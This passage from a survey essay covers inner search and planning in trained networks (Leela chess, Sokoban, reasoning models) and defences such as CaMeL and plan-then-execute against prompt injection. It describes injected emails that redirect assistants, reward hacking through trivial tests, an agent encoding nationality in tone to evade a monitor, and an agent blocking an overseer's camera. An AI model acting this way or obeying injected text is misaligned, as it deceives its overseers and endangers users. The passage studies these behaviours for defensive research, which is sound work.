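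People use "search" loosely for several abilities that can occur separately. Suppose a frozen network steers a delivery robot around a hospital. If the east lift is slow this morning and the robot uses the west lift for the rest of the day, the network is adapting to its context. If the robot keeps to the right of a corridor because it will turn right in 40 metres, the network is planning ahead. If it estimates the time for several routes and takes the quickest, it is comparing alternatives against an objective. Only a network that makes such comparisons fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimiser.

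Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition leaves out control. His distinction between selection and control also applies inside a trained network, where comparing options is called mesa-search and steering towards a goal without comparing options is called mesa-control. The robot that changes lifts may be doing only mesa-control, if its rule is to try the other lift after a long wait.

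A rule and a search can give the same answers in every test, so researchers examine the network's internal activity. They train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact, such as the robot's next turn, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test that, researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

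### Adapting to the context

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online discussion, is about networks that kept improving at a task after their weights were frozen. The task was to choose among slot machines whose odds changed every session. The networks learned to try the machines and then stay with the one that paid best.

A fixed rule can do something similar without search. Suppose a gambler has two machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, and follows the rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. The first pull is a guess, so it wins half the time on average. From the second pull on, the gambler is at the better machine 80% of the time and wins 68% of pulls (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The results improve with experience, although the rule keeps no estimate of either machine's odds.

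The evidence here is behavioural, so it is compatible with mesa-control as well as mesa-search. It is also unsurprising, since any policy that responds to observations should do better once it has some. But a participant in the discussion warned that restrictions on the base optimiser may not apply to the processes it produces. For example, even if engineers allow training to change the parameters only slightly at each step, a network that adapts through its memory could change its behaviour completely within one session.

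Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made a more specific claim in 2023 about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argued that a transformer can learn from examples in its input by running gradient descent internally. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3 whose partner is missing. Gradient descent could fit the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step, with a step size of 0.2, gives

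w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. A transformer has attention layers, which compute weighted sums over the input. If a layer weights each y by the product of its x and the new x, and then multiplies by 0.2, it produces

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6.

The results always agree because the calculations add up the same products in a different order.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a simplified one-layer transformer on problems like this. Its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent, and they shifted in the same way when the input changed slightly. More realistic networks matched less well. Deeper ones fitted a modified form of gradient descent with an extra adjustable setting, and networks with the nonlinear attention that language models use matched only approximately.

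The tasks also differ from most of what people ask of a language model. If a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks about Germany, the model must already have learned "Berlin" in training, because fitting a rule to the three examples can't produce it. The examples mainly indicate what kind of answer the person wants. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* extended the claim to GPT models by rewriting attention as a step of gradient descent. But this algebra works for any linear attention layer, whatever it has learned to do, so it cannot show that a particular model learns this way.

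One commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay about what inner search might look like, doubted that papers of this kind were conclusive. Another replied by citing two 2022 studies. In one, 12-layer transformers learned to imitate small neural networks from examples in the input, about as accurately as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. In the other, a probe could partly read the parameters of the fitted rule from the transformer's internal activity, more accurately in later layers.

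This evidence comes from behaviour and probing. At one step per layer, 12 layers cannot run 5,000 steps, so similar accuracy does not show that the method is the same. Even a transformer that did run gradient descent on its input would only be optimising how well a rule fits some examples, which does not necessarily involve choosing actions to achieve a goal.

### Chess without a search tree

Chess is a better test of planning, because strong programs have traditionally needed to search through future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put the results of that search into a network beforehand. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program, score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one computer about 8,864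 days.

They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During a game, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

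This is amortised optimisation in Millidge's sense, on a much larger scale than the room controller that learned from solved cases. The program still does some search, because the programmers wrote a step that compares about 30 moves and picks the best. It has no memory of its earlier plans, so in a winning position it could keep switching between several ways to win and never finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers had it use Stockfish when its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win.

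What happens inside the network is harder to determine from these results. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, but fell to 79.5% with 32. Extra layers could let a network follow moves further ahead, but they could equally let it apply more complicated rules about the current position. A behavioural test can't distinguish between these explanations.

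Explicit search also remained valuable. In a tournament among the programs, the network from Leela Chess Zero, another leading chess program, had a rating of 2292 when it played its top-ranked move without search, and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. With a gap of 566 points, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it, counting a draw as half a win.

### Future moves inside Leela

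*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's network with the tree search switched off, so that the network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of future moves on the squares where the pieces would land.

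The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In a typical puzzle, Leela's side sacrifices a piece (move 1), the opponent takes it (move 2), and Leela's side then makes the decisive move (move 3). If Leela looks ahead, the square where move 3 lands should already affect its choice of move 1.

To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered version into the original and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct first move. Copying the activity for the landing square of move 3 in one of the middle layers had an effect equivalent to lowering that probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the landing square of move 1 and the square they had altered, no square had nearly as large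 an effect on average.

The network also seems to carry information back from the later move to the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues found a component that often links the two moves' landing squares. Setting that link to zero changes only one of about 1.5 million such numbers, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles it was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could predict move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

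The interventions are the main evidence that the network plans ahead, because they show that it uses information about the later move. However, the researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely and tested only one line of play in each. They say that they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela's network considers alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. Cruz took this as evidence that the network considers both lines. But move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less likely makes its rival more likely. Two separate pattern detectors,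 one for each line, could therefore produce the same result without any step that compares the lines.

Cruz also found traces of moves 5 and 7, though the probe's accuracy for move 7 was low. Which components mattered depended on whether the line ended in checkmate and on which moves landed on the same square. This looks more like a collection of specialised methods, some of which work at several distances into the future, than one general search procedure. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

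*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted something like this. It argues that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room to repeat a textbook search algorithm, and will do better with shortcuts that include parts of a search. It compares the network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts developed partly through years of careful calculation but has little time to calculate now. If this is right, inspectors who look for a distinct "search module" may not find one even in a network that plans.

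### A correct answer that the network discards

A network can contain look-ahead that does not determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the final layer chose a different move. Some of these puzzles were checkmates in two moves.

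The look-ahead still worked on these puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments, they found similar effects, and a probe could predict move 3 with up to 79% accuracy. The part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. But 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network mostly played a quiet move instead.

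Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play that training built into the later layers. They tested the explanation by shifting the network's internal activity to reduce the weight it put on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

This intervention supports their explanation, but not conclusively. With it, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer, where there was no correct answer to recover. Puzzles contain far more sacrifices than ordinary games, so a general push towards aggressive play would help with both groups.

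Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the discarded puzzles, an average of 93% of its effort went to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the problem. These positions were probably too unusual to have come up in training. Removing the final layer doesn't fix the problem, because it lowers the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

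Someone inspecting a network before release might therefore find a planning mechanism and wrongly assume that it controls the output. The network might also give harmless answers in every test while computing other answers that a small change could bring out. Sandmann and colleagues cite related work on language models in which a correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but the final answer copies false examples from the prompt or agrees with the user.

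### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of a changing internal plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game to plan with, but it had a memory and ran its layers three times before each move.

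The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they formed routes from the boxes to the targets on many boards before the player had moved any box. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the network was supplying information that is not obvious from the position.

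Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. Several grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some examples, a longer route replaced a short one that had run into an obstacle. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted more accurately what the player would later do.

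The researchers then built 200 boards on which the player could take a short or a long path, and altered the network's internal activity to remove the short path from its plan. Depending on the layer they altered, the player solved the board by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts. After random changes of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. In a similar test with routes for a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

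Probing shows what the plan contains, and intervention shows that it guides the player. Whether the network compares alternatives is less certain, because the evidence for this is mainly examples of plans that changed, and a simpler process could produce some of them. For example, the network could mark every square next to a target with an arrow pointing to it, then mark every free square next to those in the same way, and so on. The arrows would spread around walls and reach the box by a shortest path without the network ever comparing two complete routes. Whether this counts as search depends on whether partial routes count as alternatives.

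The network's ability to plan on new boards may matter for safety. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it formed plans on boards unlike those in its training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or vanished during play. One argument for freezing a design is that the controller does no fresh optimisation in situations its designers did not foresee. This network worked out new routes even though its parameters were frozen.

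A readable internal plan also offers a safeguard, because a monitor could in principle check the arrows before the player moves and reject a plan that leads somewhere forbidden. However, the probes sometimes miss a step, and the network may not act on what a probe finds, as Leela's discarded checkmates show.

### Search in written text

A chess network that chooses a move in one pass can only look ahead as far as its layers allow, and Leela's limit seems to be around the seventh move. Reasoning models are language models that get past this kind of limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, without any change to their parameters.

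Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 21. The model might write down 4 and 6, calculate a product of 24, reject the pair, and then try 3 and 7. The text shows the model generating candidates, scoring them against an objective and keeping the one that passed, so no probe is needed to find this search.

Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as using a language model to guide a search through possible chains of thought. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes successful chains more likely. The design search therefore selects models partly for how well they search at runtime. Bush and colleagues compare the way their network revises its routes to the way DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, learned to notice and correct mistakes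 in its reasoning.

In Demski's terms, the model is doing selection as long as it can abandon an attempt without consequences. Trying a wrong pair of numbers only wastes a little computing time. But if a step sends an email or deletes a file, the model can't undo it by writing a better step, and the search has become part of a control process.

Longer searches can be very effective when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time. The gain is smaller if the attempts repeat the same mistake. If the checking program has a flaw, more attempts also make it more likely that one will exploit it.

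People can inspect a language model's written reasoning, but the model also does a lot of computation inside its layers to produce each word, and that computation may not appear in the text. The experiments on Leela's chess network and on Sokoban found plans in networks that produce no text.

### What frozen weights still allow

Freezing the weights does prevent lasting changes to the parameters, so operators can clear a network's memory to undo whatever it learned during a session. It also lets researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same network, which made all the interventions above possible.

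Separating design search from runtime control doesn't prevent the network from adapting during a session or from planning a route through a situation that nobody tested. It also doesn't limit the system to one level of capability, because the same parameters can perform very differently with more computation. The Sokoban network solved more boards when it had more time to compute before moving, and Leela gained hundreds of rating points from a tree search. With enough search, Leela also found many of the winning moves that its final layer had discarded.

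A release gate that approves only a set of parameters therefore leaves out part of the design. Engineers also need to specify how many steps the system may compute, what it can remember between sessions, and whether another program may run it repeatedly and choose among its answers. If they test Leela's network without search and an operator later adds 400 simulations per move, the parameters are the same, but the tests covered a much weaker player.

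## Experiments on AI systems that plan before acting

Engineers can control what a language model reads before it plans, even though they may not know how it makes its plans. In several experimental systems, one model chooses all the actions before the system reads anything an outsider could have written, and ordinary software then carries them out.

These systems plan before acting mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward its owner's inbox to a stranger. The assistant's language model receives the owner's request and the email as a single stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only the owner's instructions.

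### Sending Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison explains how it improves on his earlier design, which used two language models. In that earlier design, a planning model sees the owner's request and can call tools such as email, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

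Suppose the owner wants to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain its name and Bob's address. From this request alone, the planning model writes a program along these lines:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
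send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which contains no AI, then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model supplies the name and the address, but the planning model never sees them. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, which an outsider could have edited, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the address against the owner's rules. If the address is on a trusted list, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, the owner has to approve it.

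An attacker who adds "forward every file to me" to the notes achieves nothing, because the program has no such step. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, CaMeL stops and asks the owner. This attack would have worked against Willison's earlier design, which had no labels. If the attacker replaces the document's name with that of a salary file, the labels can block the email if Bob isn't allowed to read that file, but if he is, he receives the wrong file.

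The program here is the design, and the interpreter is the controller that runs it. The planning model may write only one program, so there may be little search, but the model decides the order of the actions before the first one happens.

This protection does not depend on recognising an attack. Willison contrasts it with filters that use AI to detect malicious text, which he considers inadequate even if they catch 99% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 500 versions has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

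Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents and their defences with simulated tools such as email and calendars. That cannot mean it completes every task. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, although this figure is second-hand and may not describe the latest version. They blame many of the failures on rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose, for example, letting the agent list calendar events after a basic check while keeping strict checks on sending email.

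Somebody also has to write and update those rules. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that owners who get too many approval requests may start to approve everything. Information can also leak indirectly. In an example from Tallam and Miller, the number of times a program fetches a web page equals a secret number, so anyone who can read the page's access logs can learn the secret by counting the visits.

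### Tasks that need a new plan

A simpler version of the idea uses a fixed list of actions in place of a program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. If the owner asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

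*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which the system checks the finished plan against fixed security rules, such as limits on where information may flow, and only then runs it in an isolated environment.

How much the agent loses by sticking to its plan depends on whether the results of one step should determine the next:

| Task | What the agent learns on the way | Effect of a fixed plan |
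|---|---|---|
| Tell my regular collaborators that I am away next week | Who they are | Little, if the plan can repeat a step for each person |
| Compare the sales outlook for two products | Whether the first database query found enough data | The agent cannot decide to run another query |
| Sort my downloads into categories | What the files contain | The agent may be unable to choose its commands in advance |
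| Carry out the steps listed in this email | The steps themselves | The agent cannot write the plan |

The first three examples come from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. They think email assistants would lose little usefulness, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions an assistant takes. The last example illustrates a limitation of CaMeL and similar systems that Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues identify in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

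A fixed plan is also only as safe as the tools in it. If an assistant commits to one command that finds files and another that moves them, instructions in a malicious file could still cause the assistant to find confidential documents and move them to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to have a separate model examine each file and return only a yes or no, or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file can then affect only its own destination.

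Foerster and colleagues tested the approach on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally look at the screen before every action. In the new system, the planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a plan that covers whatever might appear. As the plan runs, another model repeatedly describes the screen. The plan checks each description against a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and chooses between branches written in advance.

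A plan can handle many possible screens with few branches if each fact about a screen needs only a short detour, such as closing a notice. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, but the plan can deal with one fact at a time and needs about ten branches. Foerster and colleagues found that the possible states at each step were predictable enough for this to work. The plans were still much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run did not use.

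On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. For example, if an ordinary agent completed 70% of the tasks, this system would complete no more than about 40%. Planning ahead improved the performance of some smaller open models by up to 19%. An attacker can still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

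### Training one step at a time

These systems protect a plan from outsiders, but they rely on the planning model to write a good one. If training has taught the model a harmful strategy, the interpreter will carry it out unless it breaks a rule. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent reinforcement learning from teaching models some such strategies.

The experiments concerned reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then the program itself can make the second job easier by writing tests that are correct but trivial. An overseer who does not see how the steps fit together may find each one acceptable.

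Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the expected reward for the next, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action that maximises

r₀ + A,

where A is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

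Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct, and the agent's code then earns 1.0 against trivial tests and 0.6 against thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 1.9 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA leaves out the later reward, so both kinds of test get 0.9 and neither is favoured. If the overseer adds 0.2 for thoroughness, thorough tests get 1.1 and MONA reinforces writing them.

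An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because the overseer approved of each step, whereas ordinary training can discover a plan that no person understands. MONA therefore limits what the design search can find without restricting what the controller can do at runtime.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the solution. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better programs, using the same scores. (The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement,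 and the researchers think this affected what it tried during training.)

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then based its decision on the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

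The agent with ordinary training learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one pair of applications, both applicants had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the only difference was that one was Welsh and the other English. The agent described the Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications but kept the correct decisions the same, this agent's score fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA was unaffected, and did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

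The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code when the code helps a later step. It does not show that the monitor caused the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed it. They suspect the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned one point, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent could earn two points by first using a block to obstruct the camera's view. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while those that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single block as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgements, the agents needed to optimise over more steps to complete the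 task. Even with large errors, agents in some settings performed well without blocking the camera. However, the researchers had calculated the judgements from a policy that already solved the task properly, and an overseer of a superhuman agent would have no such policy.

### What MONA gives up

MONA almost inevitably earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it does not try to maximise the total. In the programming and loan experiments, the lost reward had come from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. A more serious loss would be good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, but they did not measure this loss in their experiments.

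Letting the overseer see results is an obvious way to recover some of it. The researchers tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of a model made the decision, and they used its score to judge the rewritten application. The reward hack returned because the agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through tone. Asking forecasters to predict the score could fail in the same way, because they might notice the hidden code and correctly predict that it would work.

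MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be very small for a highly capable system. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's models because they think developers can usually detect and correct those models' reward hacks.

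### Programs that people can read

MONA limits the search but still produces a neural network that nobody can read. Other researchers have used language models to search for controllers that are short programs. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) divides the search into two parts because language models are good at writing code but bad at choosing exact numbers.

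The language model receives two of the best programs so far and writes an improved one. Software replaces each number in the new program with an adjustable parameter. A numerical optimiser then runs the program in simulation, changes the parameters slightly, keeps any change that improves the score, and repeats this 100 times. The best programs go into later prompts. In symbols, the search looks for

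max over programs [ max over θ of R(program, θ) ],

where θ stands for the program's numbers and R is its total reward in simulation.

The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks and gave the search 2 to 10 hours on two consumer graphics cards. The maximum reward on each task was 1,000.

| Task | Language model alone | With numerical tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
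| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Make a two-legged "cheetah" run | 159.1 | 252 |
| Make a four-legged robot walk | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Make a simulated Unitree A1 robot walk backwards | 33.8 | 152.5 |

Tuning helped most on the walking tasks. Bosio and colleagues do not report rewards for neural networks on the same tasks, so the results do not show how much performance is lost by using a readable program instead.

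All five winning programs have fewer than 35 lines, and the one for the pendulum is easy to understand. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so when the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program builds up the swing by pushing the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. Closer to upright, the program applies two corrections, one for the angle and one for the speed of rotation.

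The other programs show that short code can still mislead. In the ball-and-cup program, one step applies only if the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup is greater than −12.071. A distance cannot be negative, so this condition is always true, and a reader can spot it and delete it.

A less obvious problem is that the cheetah program mislabels some of its inputs. According to its own description, the first eight numbers it receives are positions and the next nine are velocities, but it labels the fourth, fifth and sixth as velocities. The controller still works because the search scored only its performance, but it did not penalise wrong labels. Flint warned of the same problem with manuals. An inspector can find this mistake by checking the labels against a list of 17 inputs.

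The researchers tested these programs only in simulation, and being able to read a program does not prove that it is safe.

### Approving one version after another

A person can read a 35-line program but cannot inspect hundreds of versions of a network that keeps changing itself. Developers might instead automate the release decision with a classifier, a program trained to sort safe changes from unsafe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, argues that classifiers cannot do this job indefinitely. The preprint has a single author, and its main theorem first appeared in a companion paper, so both the theory and the experiments need independent checks.

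Let δₙ be the probability that the gate approves the nth change if that change is unsafe, and let tₙ be the probability that it approves the change if it is safe. Over an endless series of changes, Scrivens requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … to be finite, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … to be infinite.

The first condition limits the total risk. If δ stays at 1%, the sum grows forever, and one of an endless supply of unsafe changes will eventually get through. If δₙ = 0.01/n², the sum never exceeds 0.0165, so probably none will ever get through. The second condition ensures that the system keeps improving.

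The theorem says that a classifier cannot meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough and δ falls at least as fast as a schedule like this one. At each step,

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. With C = 2, β = 0.75 and the schedule above, the sum of all the tₙ is at most about 0.17. Even with a safe change on offer at every step forever, the gate would on average approve less than one.

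Scrivens tested classifiers on a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Random changes to a safe version left it safe about 19% of the time. A classifier trained once on 200 examples approved 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones over 500 steps. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. Eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions, including one that had classified all its training examples correctly.

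The number 18 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because any gate with a constant error rate above zero fails the first condition, however small the rate. The classifiers also judged changes from the network's parameters or simple summaries of them, not from how the robot behaved. Two other gates that ran full simulations of each change approved nothing unsafe in 200 steps, but this took about as much computation as the safety test the gate was supposed to replace.

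In practice, the risk depends on how many changes the gate reviews. Suppose one change in ten is unsafe and the gate approves 1% of unsafe changes. A developer who releases a version every month has about a 1.2% chance of releasing an unsafe one in a year. A system that changes itself 500 times has about a 39% chance of making at least one unsafe change. Scrivens accepts that the argument does not rule out classifiers for short deployments whose operators can tolerate some risk.

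### Measuring how far the network has moved

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version that has passed a safety test and approves only small changes to it. If the robot stays at least a distance m from danger, and changing the parameters by one unit moves its path by at most L, then any change smaller than

r = m / L

is safe. In the main experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. The gate approved all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation. Like Dalrymple's proof checker, this gate relies on a mathematical guarantee, but only if L is a true upper limit. Here, Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the largest value by 2.5. Calculated limits are also available for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but they allow much smaller changes.

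The comparison with the classifiers is uneven because the successful gate received changes about 30 times smaller than the classifiers did. When Scrivens gave the gate changes of the original size, it approved none.

Small steps also mean small improvements. Searching within one approved region improved the robot's performance by about 3%. Scrivens then ran a new safety test at the edge of the region, drew a new region around the version that passed, and repeated the process. Searching ten regions this way improved performance by about 10%.

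The method failed in one of five runs of a task where a robot arm had to avoid obstacles, with 6 unsafe approvals in 400 checks. The other four runs had none. In a typical run, the distance to danger had shrunk almost to zero, which leaves little room for error in the estimate of L.

Scrivens also applied the gate while training part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. With a safety test of ten hostile prompts, the gate approved 79% of 200 training steps without a new test, and the model passed all 42 tests on the remaining steps. With a stricter test of 50 prompts, the gate approved about 76% of the steps, but the model failed 20 of 49 tests and did not count as safe at the end. The approval rate changed little because the gate measures how far the parameters have moved, which does not depend on the number of prompts in the test.

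## Failures that began in the design stage

A gate between search and release protects people only if the search itself does no harm. The heating program meets this condition because the 199 gains it rejected ran only in a simulated house. Other searches test their candidates on real equipment, or in software with connections the designers haven't noticed.

A design search can go wrong in two ways. It may produce something that works only under test conditions, or it may change something outside itself while it is still running. Better tests before release can catch the first problem, but they come too late to prevent damage done during the search.

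### Circuits that used their surroundings

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a search, first presented in 1996, that tested every candidate circuit on a physical chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson used 100 reconfigurable cells in one corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. He gave the circuit no clock, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

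The search started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, with two or three random changes in each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

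Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, so an inspector with a complete wiring diagram would have judged the cell useless, but fixing its value badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that the cell acted through the power supply wiring or an electromagnetic effect between neighbouring cells.

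The circuit worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search. It began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on a second chip of the same model, but the paper reports no such test. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages.

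That remedy works for conditions somebody thinks to vary. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a condition that would have been hard to guess. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that oscillated 25,000 times a second without the usual capacitors. Early attempts almost never oscillated, so to get the search started he changed the score to reward any strong output, even noise.

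Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals stayed steady throughout each two-millisecond measurement. In other experiments, one circuit stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring it with, and some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

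None of this harmed anyone, and a trial in another building would probably have exposed the radio. But the experimenters had not listed every connection between their candidates and the room, and in this case the one they missed only let signals in.

### Simulators and scoring rules with mistakes in them

Moving the search into a simulator removes the soldering iron and the radio waves, but the search then relies on a model that may contain errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work on simulated evolution.

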